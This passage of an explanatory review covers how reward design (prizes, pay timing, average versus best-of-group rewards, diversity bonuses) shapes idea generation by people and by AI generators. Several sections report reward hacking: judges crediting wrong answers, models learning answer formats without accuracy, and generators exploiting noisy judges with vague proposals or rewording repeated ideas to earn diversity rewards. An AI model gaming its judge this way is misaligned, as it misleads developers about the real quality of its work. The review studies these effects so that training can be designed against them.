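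The experiment was small, with 42 submissions from a sample about half the planned size. The difference in novelty was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.14) when Graff Zivin and Lyons replaced ranks with scores adjusted for each judge's mean and spread. They suspect that judges avoid giving very different scores, which would make the gap harder to see. The novelty difference was their main prediction, so it is more credible than one picked out afterwards from five criteria, but it needs repeating in a larger contest.

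The explanation is also uncertain. The working paper reported that the effect came from teams and from people who were more willing to take risks. In the published version, Graff Zivin and Lyons say that the data can't rule out that teams and individuals were affected equally, and that they found no evidence that people who liked risk performed better under the single prize. The novelty result may still be correct, but the experiment doesn't establish that risk-taking caused it.

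A developer could copy this design by training two versions of one generator. For each group of 20 proposals, one version would receive the whole reward for its top proposal. The other would receive the same total divided among its top ten in the proportions of the Mexican contest, from 40% for first place down to 4% for tenth. Judges who didn't know which version wrote each proposal would score them for novelty, feasibility and overall quality. The developer should also compare the best proposals, since the published results from Mexico cover averages and don't show whether the single prize produced a better winner.

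People can respond to a prize before they write anything, because they read the rules and decide what kind of idea to pursue. A generator changes only after the reward has reinforced some of its proposals, so a single prize can't encourage bold ideas that never appear among the samples. A person might choose a safe idea for fear of ending up with nothing, but that fear has no direct counterpart in training that maximizes the average reward. The developer could describe the prize in the prompt, but any change in the proposals would then show how the model responds to the wording, not how it responds to the reward.

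### More prizes, with a limit for each person

The conclusion of *Markets for ideas* (Kireyev, 2020) seems to favor the opposite rule. The study uses data from a platform where members submit ideas to major advertisers. Members can submit more than one idea to a contest. A jury rates every idea, and the sponsor then ranks the ideas and pays the winners.

Kireyev estimated a model of how members, juries and sponsors behave, then simulated what they would do under other rules, without changing the rules of any actual contest. Ratings and sponsors' choices show how likely an idea with a given rating is to win. The ratings also show how much members differ in ability, and the number of ideas they submit suggests how much effort it takes them to write another one.

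With the total award held constant, offering more prizes but limiting how many each member could win worked better in the simulations. Without the limit, a strong member who submits several ideas might win several of the prizes. Kireyev describes the approach as a handicap on advantaged participants, which makes the competition more even and gives weaker members a better reason to take part.

This result is compatible with the Mexican experiment. Graff Zivin and Lyons measured novelty and assigned the prizes after people had registered, while in Kireyev's model people decide whether to enter, and the outcomes include participation and total quality. More participants can raise total quality without improving the best idea. An advertiser that will make only one commercial may therefore care less about Kireyev's gains than the platform does.

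A limit on prizes per entrant is meaningless when all the proposals come from one model, and the closest equivalent is a limit per approach. Suppose a judge's top five proposals for a child-proof container include four versions of the same grip-sensitive lid. If there are five prizes and no limit, all four versions would win one. With a limit of one prize per approach, only the best version would win, and the other four prizes would go to different designs.

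A developer could train generators with and without this limit and compare the quality and variety of their proposals. Someone would have to decide when two proposals count as the same approach, which is harder than checking whether two entries came from the same person. If several different models compete, the developer could instead limit the rewards for each model, which is closer to the rule Kireyev simulated.

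### Pay that tolerates early failure

The timing of pay can also affect what people try. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested this in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each person's pay depended only on their own results, so it wasn't a contest.

Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. In each period, they chose a location, a price, a color and the amounts of sugar and lemon, which gave more than six million combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district and mentioned never having tried another location. The best location was the school, but lemonade sold there had to be sweet, pink and cheap instead of sour, green and expensive, so moving there without changing the recipe would have failed.

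The researchers compared three pay schemes with about 50 people in each. One group received a fixed wage. Another received half of its profits from all 20 periods, which is ordinary pay for performance. The third received half of its profits from only the last ten periods, so bad results in the first ten did not reduce its pay.

| Result | Fixed wage | Share of all profits | Share of later profits only |
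|---|---|---|---|
| First ten periods spent away from the business district | 60% | 51% | 82% |
| People selling at the school in the final period | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Average profit per period, in experimental francs | 102 | 96 | 111 |

People who earned a share of all profits did worst, mostly because they kept adjusting the old manager's recipe. The fixed-wage group experimented more, but less carefully. Its members spent 24 seconds on each decision, while the other groups spent about 30. Only 55% of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82% of the group paid for later profits. That group worked hard even in the ten unpaid periods, because what they learned would help them earn money afterwards.

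The scheme could also have worked by hinting that the experimenter wanted people to explore, since it didn't pay them for the first ten periods. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people both profit-sharing schemes and used a die roll to choose which one applied. Of those who got the later-profits scheme, 69% still ended at the school.

A threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit. In another version, people received a share of later profits, but anyone who had earned less than 800 francs after ten periods was dismissed. Participants could reach that amount without leaving the business district. Only 45% of those who were not dismissed ended at the school. Paying 250 francs to anyone who was dismissed raised this to 65%.

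These results have strongly influenced research on pay and innovation, and other economists are now checking them. Huang, Jiang and Li (2026) registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

Part of the effect is arithmetic and should also apply to a generator. Suppose a safe strategy earns 100 francs per period. Exploring earns 60 per period for the first ten periods, then has an even chance of finding a strategy that earns 140 per period. If it fails, earnings return to 100. Over all 20 periods, the safe strategy earns 2,000 francs and exploring earns an average of 1,800. Over the last ten, the safe strategy earns 1,000 and exploring earns an average of 1,200. Exploring is therefore the better choice if the reward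 counts only the last ten periods, but not if it counts all 20.

Many training systems score a proposal once, as soon as the generator has written it, so no early draft can fail without penalty. A developer could instead let the generator revise each proposal several times in response to criticism or test results. One version of the training would reward the average score of all the drafts, and the other would reward only the last draft. If Ederer and Manso's result carries over, the generator trained on the second version will try more unusual first drafts and finish with better proposals.

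People on a fixed wage still explored, presumably out of curiosity, and 60% of them ended in the best location. The fixed wage would not carry over to an AI generator, which would learn nothing from equal rewards, as with any group of tied scores. Among people who earned a share of all profits, the more risk-averse explored less and were less likely to end at the school.

A developer of automated research may abandon any line of work whose first experiments disappoint, which is much like dismissing a worker. People threatened with dismissal avoided new locations from the start, spending only 47% of the first ten periods away from the business district. The threat wouldn't change what a generator with fixed parameters proposes, so the developer would lose only the abandoned lines of work. Training the generator on the surviving work, however, may teach it to stop proposing ideas that start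 badly. Comparing a strict cut-off with a lenient one, with and without further training, would separate the two effects.

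## Should training reward the average proposal or the best one?

Suppose a generator can write two kinds of idea. A safe idea always scores 1. A risky one scores 10 5% of the time and otherwise scores 0, so its average is 0.5. If training rewards the average score, the generator should learn to write safe ideas. But a developer who samples 20 ideas and carries out only the best one would do better with risky ideas. The probability that at least one of 20 risky ideas succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, so the expected best score is about 6.4, compared with 1 for 20 safe ideas.

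The answer depends on how many ideas the developer compares. With two, safe ideas are still slightly ahead (1 against 0.98), but with three, risky ideas lead by 1.4 to 1. A winner-take-all prize gives contest entrants a similar reason to take risks.

Ordinary group-relative training favors safe ideas. In 60% of groups with ten safe and ten risky ideas, no risky idea succeeds, so each safe idea has an advantage of +1 and each risky one has −1. If exactly one risky idea succeeds, the nine failures, at −0.47 each, cancel out its advantage of +4.24. Training favors risky ideas on balance only when two or more of them succeed, which happens in less than 9% of groups.

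### Higher averages without better winners

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this gap between the average and the best in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, when they trained a generator with an execution reward based on real experiments. The generator proposed improvements to existing code for training AI models, and a language model implemented each one.

In the post-training problem, the code taught a small model to solve maths questions, and the reward was that model's accuracy on a validation set. In the pre-training problem, the code trained a small language model from scratch for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. An idea that failed to run scored 0 in both problems.

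Si and colleagues trained the generator, Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B, using standard GRPO with very large groups. For each problem, the model received a single prompt with the existing code and a request for improvements.

| | Post-training | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per round | 256 | 128 |
| Rounds of training | 40 | 68 |
| Average reward at the start | 0.253 | 0.194 |
| Average reward at the end | 0.343 | 0.246 |
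| Best reward in each round | No upward trend | No upward trend |
| Reward of the unmodified code | 0.480 | 0.307 |

The average reward rose by about a third in one problem and a quarter in the other, while the best reward only fluctuated. Even at the end, the average was below what the unmodified code would have earned, because it includes failed runs. If every idea that ran had only matched the unmodified code, an increase in the share of ideas that ran from 63% to 80% would have produced the whole gain in pre-training. The generator may therefore have learned mainly to write ideas that run.

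The ideas also became much more alike. In pre-training, the number of ideas that proposed one of two simple changes rose from 51 of the 128 in a round at the start to 119 at the end. One change replaced the network's method of rescaling its internal values with an older method, and the other averaged the model's parameters over several points in its training. The generator's reasoning before each idea became much shorter, although the ideas stayed about the same length.

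Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training problem:

- They added ideas from the previous round, with their results, to the prompt. This brought no significant improvement in the early rounds.
- They added a reward of up to 0.3 for length. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the total reward didn't rise.
- They penalized ideas that shared many words with those of the previous round. The ideas did not become more alike, and accuracy tended to rise, but not markedly more than in the main run.

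They stopped all three runs early, so a later benefit remains possible.

Evolutionary search gave better results without changing the generator's parameters. In each round, a language model received some of the earlier ideas and their results. It then wrote variants combining the strengths of ideas that had beaten the unmodified code, along with new ideas unlike the earlier ones. Within ten rounds, the search raised accuracy in post-training from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. In pre-training, it cut the time to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although human experts had reduced it to 2.1.

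Each search used 500 or 800 ideas, while the training runs used about 10,000 and 8,700. The comparison is unfair to training because the searches used Claude-4.5-Opus, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and GPT-5, all much stronger than Qwen3-30B. Search also had limits, since only Claude-4.5-Opus kept finding better ideas as the rounds went on.

### Averaging or failed runs?

The averaging objective could have kept the best ideas from improving, because it favors reliable ideas over risky ones. The automated executor could also have held them back by failing on complex ideas that a better programmer could have made work.

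There is good evidence that the executor mattered. In the first 20 rounds, ideas that followed the longest reasoning ran successfully less often than those that followed the shortest. Si and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning goes with more complex ideas, so the generator learned to reason less. Some failures clearly came from the executor rather than the idea. In a separate test on the post-training problem, Claude-4.5-Sonnet carried out 84% of its own ideas, but GPT-5 carried out only 42% of the same ideas.

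The scale of the pre-training reward made failures even more damaging. The best idea from any of the searches had a loss of 3.141, which is a reward of 0.318. That is only 4% more than the unmodified code, so the idea would have to run about 96% of the time to earn the same average reward as a trivial change that always runs. In post-training, where good ideas raise the score more, 69% would be enough. The two explanations overlap, because averaging turns a lower chance of running into a lower reward.

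Failed runs can't fully explain the loss of variety. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same narrowing in training that ran no experiments. The generator learned from the history of software projects, and a reward model then scored its ideas by predicting how useful each change would be. On a benchmark built from the records of a pre-training contest, the most common family of methods made up 42% of ideas before GRPO and 62% afterwards.

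More accurate reward models made this worse. Zou and colleagues compared three that ranked pairs of ideas correctly 55%, 67% and 83% of the time, and the leading family's share was 49%, 59% and 62.5%, respectively. They suggest that a more accurate model ranks the families more consistently, so training favors the leading one more strongly.

But narrowing didn't always hold back the best ideas. On the task used for training, GRPO raised both the average score and the best of eight. On other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight barely changed. These scores are the reward model's predictions, so they don't measure how well the ideas would have worked.

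An experiment with four generators could separate the two explanations. Two would be rewarded for the average proposal in a group and two for the best one, and one of each pair would have a stronger executor that retries failed ideas. If the stronger executor improves the best ideas even under the average reward, failed runs were the main problem. If the best ideas improve only under the best-of-group reward, averaging was the main problem. The three remedies that Si and colleagues tried changed neither the averaging nor the executor.

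### How best-of-group training gives credit

A best-of-group reward usually aims at max@k, the expected highest score among k proposals:

max@k = E[max(r₁, r₂, …, r_k)]

With k = 1, this is the average. If every score is 0 or 1, it is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k.

To train on this objective, the developer needs to know how much each proposal contributes to the maximum. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, derive a rule for this. The developer samples more than k proposals, scores them and considers every group of k that they could form. Then

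advantage of a proposal = average best score of the groups with it − average best score of the groups without it

If four proposals score 6, 7, 7 and 8, and k = 2, every pair that includes the 8 has a best score of 8 and every pair without it has a best score of 7, so the 8 has an advantage of +1. The pairs that include the 6 have best scores of 7, 7 and 8, an average of 7.33. The pairs without it average 7.67, so the 6 has an advantage of −0.33. Each 7 has the same advantage as the 6. In this group, training therefore penalizes a bad proposal no more than a mediocre one, which is what a developer who wants bold attempts would hope for.

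*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses a more gradual method, giving a proposal with score r a weight of e^(βr). Apart from a penalty for drifting from the original model, the proposal's advantage is its weight divided by the average weight, minus 1. A larger β makes the objective favor high scores more strongly. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) explains that the objective becomes the average score as β approaches zero and the maximum score as β grows without limit.

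| Objective | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 7 | Score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (score minus mean) | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Best of two | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | +1 |
| Exponential weights, β = 1 | −0.71 | −0.21 | −0.21 | +1.14 |
| Exponential weights, β = 3 | −0.99 | −0.82 | −0.82 | +2.63 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found it hard to choose one β that worked well on every task. A large β made early training unstable, and a small one made the advantages almost zero later, when improvements became tiny. They therefore adjusted β for each group so that the weights were about as uneven as if half the proposals shared all the weight equally.

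With max@k, the developer has to choose k. The next table shows which mix of the safe and risky ideas from the opening example gives the highest max@k if each idea is an independent draw.

| k | Expected best, all safe | Expected best, all risky | Best share of risky ideas | Expected best with that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 49% | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.26 | 84% | 2.41 |
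| 20 | 1 | 6.42 | 96% | 6.48 |

For every k above 1, a mixture of safe and risky ideas does best, because a safe idea is useful when all the risky ones fail. A best-of-group reward can therefore preserve some variety without a separate diversity bonus. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a maximum when several reward functions could be right. In a test with two competing preferences, its method kept producing both kinds of answer.

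The value of k should match the number of proposals the developer will later compare. A generator trained for k = 20 would be a poor choice for someone who wants a single idea, because its average score would be only 0.52.

Best-of-group training is also noisier than training on the average. In its simplest form, it credits every proposal in a group with the group's best score. A poor proposal grouped with an excellent one therefore gets as much credit as the excellent one, and this error averages out only over many groups.

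Forming every possible group from the same samples reduces this noise. *The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) shows how to count the groups without listing them. Eight proposals form 70 groups of four. The highest-scoring proposal is the best in 35 of them, the second in 20 and the third in 10, while the bottom three are never the best. The top three therefore have the best score in 65 of the 70 groups, so an accidental change in one of their scores can alter the whole update.

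Subtracting a suitable baseline also helps. An earlier method gives each proposal credit for its expected improvement over the best of k − 1 others. This credit is never negative, so the method never pushes a proposal down, however bad it is. Takashiro and colleagues' rule makes the advantages in each group add up to zero. When they trained a model on maths problems, their estimate of the noise in the updates was 77.4% lower than with the earlier method.

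### Results on code and maths

Programming and maths provide most of the evidence that training on the average can harm the best of many attempts. When Bagirov and colleagues trained a model on programming problems with ordinary GRPO, the share it solved in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several other studies with the same pattern.

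Bagirov and colleagues then trained the model on max@k. Their version corrects for reusing each batch of samples after the model has begun to change. The scores below are based on the share of tests the programs passed on two sets of programming problems.

| Training | CodeContests, one attempt | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one attempt | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
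| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Average reward | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Best-of-group reward | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

Compared with training on the average reward, training on the best-of-group reward gave better results at 128 attempts and slightly worse ones at a single attempt, as intended, but the gains were small. Training on the average reward for four passes over the problems instead of one scored 0.627 on LiveCodeBench, higher than one pass with the best-of-group reward.

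The details of the method also matter, because a developer can choose the right objective and still end up with a worse generator. Bagirov and colleagues tested four other best-of-group methods, and at 128 attempts, all four did worse than the untrained model on both of these sets. One of them did worse on all five sets in the study.

In maths, Takashiro and colleagues trained two models with k = 2 and tested them on five benchmarks. Their rule raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, compared with the earlier method, by 5.2% for one model and 2.4% for the other. Ordinary GRPO remained competitive when the model had only a few attempts. All the rewards came from answers that a program could check, and the researchers say noisy rewards still need testing.

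*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method, MaxRL, for tasks with pass-or-fail rewards. It divides each update by the number of successes in the group instead of the number of samples. One success in 20 samples therefore gets 20 times its usual weight, which helps the model learn from problems it rarely solves. According to *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), MaxRL amounts to training on a weighted sum of pass@1, pass@2 and so on, and it has beaten training on pass@k. MaxRL might suit a developer who doesn't know in advance how many proposals people will compare.

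The largest gain comes from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who kept training a model on one problem to find a single excellent solution. In one test, the model wrote programs for a graphics processor, and faster programs earned higher rewards. Some versions started each attempt from a promising earlier program, and others started from scratch. The table gives the fastest program's running time in microseconds, so lower is better.

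| Training objective | Starting from earlier programs | Starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the highest scores | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Average score | 1,986 | 5,329 |
| No training | 2,061 | 5,352 |

When attempts started from earlier programs, favoring the highest scores led to a program that ran in 39% less time than the one from rewarding the average. Rewarding the average was hardly better than no training in that setup. The choice of objective made almost no difference when attempts started from scratch. These figures compare only the best program from each run, so some of the gap may be luck. They still suggest that a developer who tries rewarding the best proposal in each group should also let the generator revise its earlier proposals.

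Favoring the highest scores can also narrow the search too soon. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that a direction that scores low now may lead to something valuable after further work. They added a bonus for continuations that a second model predicted poorly. The resulting method improved on that of Yuksekgonul and colleagues in five of six mathematical tasks.

In these tests of best-of-group rewards, the models wrote programs or answers to maths problems, which a computer could check directly. None of the tests used proposals. Training on proposals has mostly used ordinary GRPO, as in the work of Tong, Goel and Si and their colleagues. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) also used it, to reward research ideas for differing from related work found by an online search.

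The results for programs may not apply to proposals. A model that writes a program supplies both the idea and its implementation, so it can learn to avoid mistakes in either. Someone else has to carry out a proposal, so its score depends partly on how well they do it. If the executor can never make a certain kind of idea work, that kind always scores 0, and even rewarding the best proposal in a group can't reveal its value.

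### Lucky scores and wrong ones

A best-of-group reward can't distinguish a risky idea that succeeds one time in 20 from a worthless one that the judge overrates one time in 20. Suppose a worthless proposal has a 5% chance of receiving a 10 by mistake and otherwise gets 0. Its average score is 0.5, so training on the average would still favor the safe idea that scores 1. But the expected best score among 20 such worthless proposals is 6.4, so training on the best score would lead the generator to write more of them.

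Small errors have a similar effect. If 20 proposals are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. A generator can raise that top score by making its proposals harder to judge consistently, for example by leaving them vague. Best-of-N selection on noisy scores has the same weakness, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) warns that it can pick low-quality outputs with high scores.

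A second, independent score offers some protection. In the example, a worthless proposal would mistakenly receive a 10 twice only 0.25% of the time. If the developer gives a 10 only when both scores are 10, the expected best score among 20 worthless proposals drops from 6.4 to 0.5, below the safe idea's score. A genuine success would still count if it scored 10 again. The check adds little work because only proposals that first receive a 10 need it, about one in 20. For execution rewards, the developer would repeat the winning experiment with different random numbers.

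If the judge makes the same mistake every time, neither repeating the check nor rewarding the average proposal protects against it. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model trained on maths questions was rewarded only for using the correct answer format. It used that format 97% of the time, but its accuracy improved only a third as much as that of a model rewarded for correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a worse case, in which the judge accepted more and more answers while fewer of them were correct.

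A stronger judge makes fewer such errors but still makes some. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models trained on medical and scientific questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. The stronger of two judges agreed with a reference panel 92% of the time. But when that judge began to credit a criterion during training, the panel disagreed in 15–21% of medical cases and 19–28% of scientific ones.

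## What makes proposals alike, and can a reward keep them different?

The formula μ ln(N) for the gain from drawing many proposals assumes that the draws are independent, which is rarely true of samples from one generator. A simple model gives the size of the loss. Suppose that quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that every pair of proposals in a pool has the same correlation ρ. Each proposal's quality then consists of a part that the whole pool shares and a part of its own:

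quality = √ρ · shared part + √(1 − ρ) · own part

Picking the best proposal exploits the differences between proposals, and the shared part is the same for all of them, so on average it adds nothing to the winner. That leaves

expected best = √(1 − ρ) · m(N)

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent draws, about 1.16 for five draws and 2.51 for 100. With ρ = 0.8, the square root is 0.447, so the best of 100 proposals is expected to be only 1.12 standard deviations above the mean. Five independent proposals would do slightly better.

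| Number of proposals | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

A developer with 100 proposals and a correlation of 0.8 would gain 0.33 by writing ten times as many. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 would gain 0.65, about twice as much, without any extra proposals.

Similarity also makes the result less reliable. The quality of the best of the 100 similar proposals has a standard deviation of about 0.91 across pools, compared with 0.67 for the best of five independent ones, because a bad shared part lowers the quality of every proposal in the pool.

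The correlation in this formula is between the proposals' qualities, so two proposals count as alike here if they would succeed or fail together, whether or not their texts are similar. For example, two child-proof closures that look completely different may both depend on the same untested plastic. Two nearly identical abstracts may also describe experiments with opposite outcomes. Researchers can seldom observe this correlation directly, so they use substitutes such as the similarity of images or words.

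### Designers who copy themselves

In logo contests, designers who receive a top rating tend to submit nearly the same design again. Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, studied 122 such contests on an online platform. The average contest lasted eight days, offered a single prize of $250 and drew 96 designs from 33 freelancers. The sponsor could rate any design from one to five stars while the contest was open. Designers saw their own ratings and all the competing designs. They also saw how many competing designs had each rating, but not which ones.

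A computer program compared each new logo with the same designer's best-rated earlier work, on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). After a designer's first five-star rating, similarity rose by 0.9 relative to designers with low ratings, so the next logo was almost a replica. When a rival also had a five-star design, this increase was about half as large. Competition made no measurable difference to designers with low ratings, who had little reason to reuse their work.

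Too much competition made designers give up. Gross estimated what a designer with a five-star rating would do near the end of a contest. With no five-star rivals, the designer would make a small change to earlier work and keep competing in 46% of cases. Original designs were most common with exactly one such rival, at 52%. With three or more, the designer's next entry had an almost 70% chance of being their last.

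The timing of the ratings makes this fairly strong evidence that competition changed what designers did. Sponsors logged in erratically, so Gross could compare designers who had seen a rating with others whose rating hadn't arrived yet. Designers didn't respond to ratings that came later. A panel of professional designers also preferred original designs to slightly changed ones on average, but disagreed more about the original ones, which fits the idea that originality is riskier but has a higher average payoff.

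The study measures how much designers repeat their own work, not how much their work resembles other designers'. Even logos unusually close to a rival's best-rated work had a similarity of only about 0.27. If 33 people each repeat their own idea, the sponsor still gets 33 ideas. A generator is more like a single designer than a crowd, so if training makes it repeat its best-scoring idea, the sponsor may get only that idea.

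### What feedback and examples do to the pool

Ratings encourage people to repeat themselves, but they also help them improve. In *Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development*, Gross (2017) studied 4,294 logo contests. When a designer's first entry was worth one star, the second was better in 51% of cases if the designer had seen the rating before submitting it, and in 26% if not. For first entries worth four stars, the figures were 11% and 6%. Ratings also drove some designers away by showing them how poor their chances were. In simulations, the improvement outweighed the loss of these designers, and rating every design produced 5.5 times as many top-rated designs as rating none.

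*Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* (Wooten and Ulrich, 2017) reports a field experiment with six week-long logo contests, in which entrants received accurate daily ratings, random ratings or none. A panel of consumers then judged the entries. The contests with accurate ratings had more participation and higher average quality, but their best entries were no better than those in the other contests, and may have been worse. Quality also became more uniform as the contests with accurate ratings went on.

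These results are compatible, since a contest can attract many more five-star designs without getting a better winner, and a five-star scale can't separate excellent designs from very good ones. Six contests are too few to settle how the quality of the best designs changes, but the pattern matches that of Si and colleagues' generator, whose ideas improved on average while its best ideas did not.

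People working separately don't often duplicate each other's ideas. A 2011 experiment by Kornish and Ulrich found that less than 13% of ideas were redundant in several domains. That changes somewhat when entrants can see each other's work. In *The Impact of Visibility in Innovation Tournaments*, Wooten and Ulrich (2015) ran eight design contests, some with visible entries and some with hidden ones, and received 665 entries from 224 people. Students grouped related designs to measure how similar the entries were.

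Visible entries attracted more participants but made early submissions more alike. They helped people who entered only once, who submitted better entries when the best entry on display was better. Among people who entered repeatedly, those who already had good designs improved more when they couldn't see anyone else's. Quality also varied more in the contests with hidden entries, which is useful to a sponsor who needs only the best entry. Examples therefore seem more useful to newcomers than to people who already have a good idea.

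Developers show examples to generators too, usually by searching for related papers and adding them to the prompt. This makes ideas more accurate and up to date. But Shahhosseini and colleagues report that better search results often make the output less varied, because the model relies too heavily on the passages it receives. A search for the most similar papers also keeps ideas close to well-known clusters of work.

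One alternative is to follow links between ideas in a graph, which can lead from one field to another. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe a comparison in which a system called Graph of AI Ideas scored 3.83 for novelty, against 3.21 for a system that followed a chain of related papers and 2.44 for an ordinary prompt. These scores measure the novelty of each idea, not how much the ideas differed from each other. If all 100 samples receive the same papers, even surprising ones, the papers add to what the samples have in common. Giving each sample a different selection should avoid this.

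### AI-written text in grant proposals

Grant funding shows what may happen when many people use similar models to write competing proposals. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed the abstracts of awards made by two US agencies from 2021 to 2025, about 57,000 from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 74,000 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two universities also gave them about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH proposals, including rejected ones.

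The researchers used word frequencies to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited. To measure distinctiveness, they turned each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated its average distance from everything the same agency had funded the previous year. They then ranked the abstracts by that distance.

Abstracts with more AI-written text were less distinctive at both agencies, among submitted proposals as well as awards. An increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a modest drop in distinctiveness, about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and about 4 for NIH awards. The researchers found this drop when comparing grants by the same investigator, so it doesn't simply reflect which people use AI.

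To check whether a change in writing style could explain this result, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without altering their scientific content. Their average distinctiveness hardly changed, which suggests that the later abstracts differed in substance.

The study can't establish that AI caused the change. As Qian and colleagues point out, people may use AI more for proposals that were already routine. The measure is also closer to novelty than to diversity, since it compares proposals with past awards and not with each other. Proposals that all become more similar to the same past awards probably also become more alike, but they could each resemble those awards in different ways.

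At NIH, the same increase in AI use was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding, while at NSF there was no clear relationship. The reason for the difference is unknown. If reviewers favor proposals that resemble recent awards, applicants have a reason to write more proposals like that, whether or not they use AI. Training a generator to predict those reviewers' choices would also push it toward such proposals, more strongly with each round.

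### Rewards for rare approaches

The most direct remedy is to reward unusual proposals more. A developer can sample a group of proposals, have a judge sort them by approach, and divide each proposal's score by the number that take the same approach. Suppose seven of eight container designs are grip-sensitive lids that score 8, and the eighth is a two-step latch that scores 6. Each lid now gets 8/7, or about 1.14, and the latch keeps its 6. Training then favors the latch until both approaches receive the same reward, at about four lids for every three latches.

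This rule also preserves bad approaches. If a third approach always scores 2, the balance is half lids, three-eighths latches and one-eighth the third approach. A minimum score would exclude the third approach, provided the judge can recognize a hopeless approach.

Multiplying the score by a measure of difference can do more damage. Two nearly identical proposals that each score 8 and have a difference of 0.1 would earn 0.8 each, while two mediocre ones that each score 5 and have a difference of 0.9 would earn 4.5 each. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* raises this objection to diversity bonuses in general, since they can rank a generator with worse but more varied output above a better one.

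Any such bonus also gives the generator an incentive to disguise repeated ideas with new wording, which is usually much easier to produce than a new idea. If it describes the seven lids as a "pressure-calibrated closure", a "grip-signature cap" and so on, and the judge accepts them as seven approaches, each lid earns 8 instead of 1.14.

### Credit for what a proposal adds to the set

SetPO, a method by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, doesn't require anyone to sort proposals into approaches. It measures how much each sample adds to the diversity of its group, using embeddings to give every pair a similarity between 0 and 1. The calculation has four steps:

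1. For each sample, average its similarity to the others in the group. Call this its crowding, m.
2. Compute −ln(1 + m) for each sample and average the results. This is the diversity of the group, and it is higher when the samples are less crowded.
3. Remove one sample and calculate the diversity of the rest. The sample's contribution is the diversity with it minus the diversity without it.
4. Multiply the contribution by a weight λ and add it to the sample's ordinary advantage.

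Suppose a group contains three lids with a similarity of 0.9 to each other and a latch with a similarity of 0.1 to each lid. Each lid has a crowding of 0.63 and the latch has a crowding of 0.1, which gives the group a diversity of −0.39. Removing the latch lowers diversity to −0.64, so the latch contributes +0.25. Removing one of the lids instead raises diversity to −0.30, so each lid contributes −0.09.

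With λ = 1, these contributions are small compared with ordinary advantages. If the lids score 7 and the latch 4, their advantages are +0.58 and −1.73, and the contribution only raises the latch to −1.48, which is reasonable for a design three points worse. But the standard formula would give the same advantages if the latch scored 6.9. A developer who wants the contribution to decide close cases should therefore use the variant that only subtracts the mean.

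Li and colleagues found that adding SetPO to group-relative training raised a model's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. They also tested it on puzzles in which models combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model trained with SetPO found at least two different correct answers to 415 puzzles, compared with 351 for ordinary training, and averaged 3.5 different answers on those puzzles instead of 2.3. The added variety didn't reduce accuracy here, perhaps because a model that keeps using several methods is less likely to settle on a poor one.

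In these tests, a program could check every answer, but a proposal could earn credit for new wording without a new idea. For example, rewording one of the three lid proposals so that its measured similarity to the others falls from 0.9 to 0.1 raises its contribution from −0.09 to +0.10, nearly the same as a proposal with a different idea would get.

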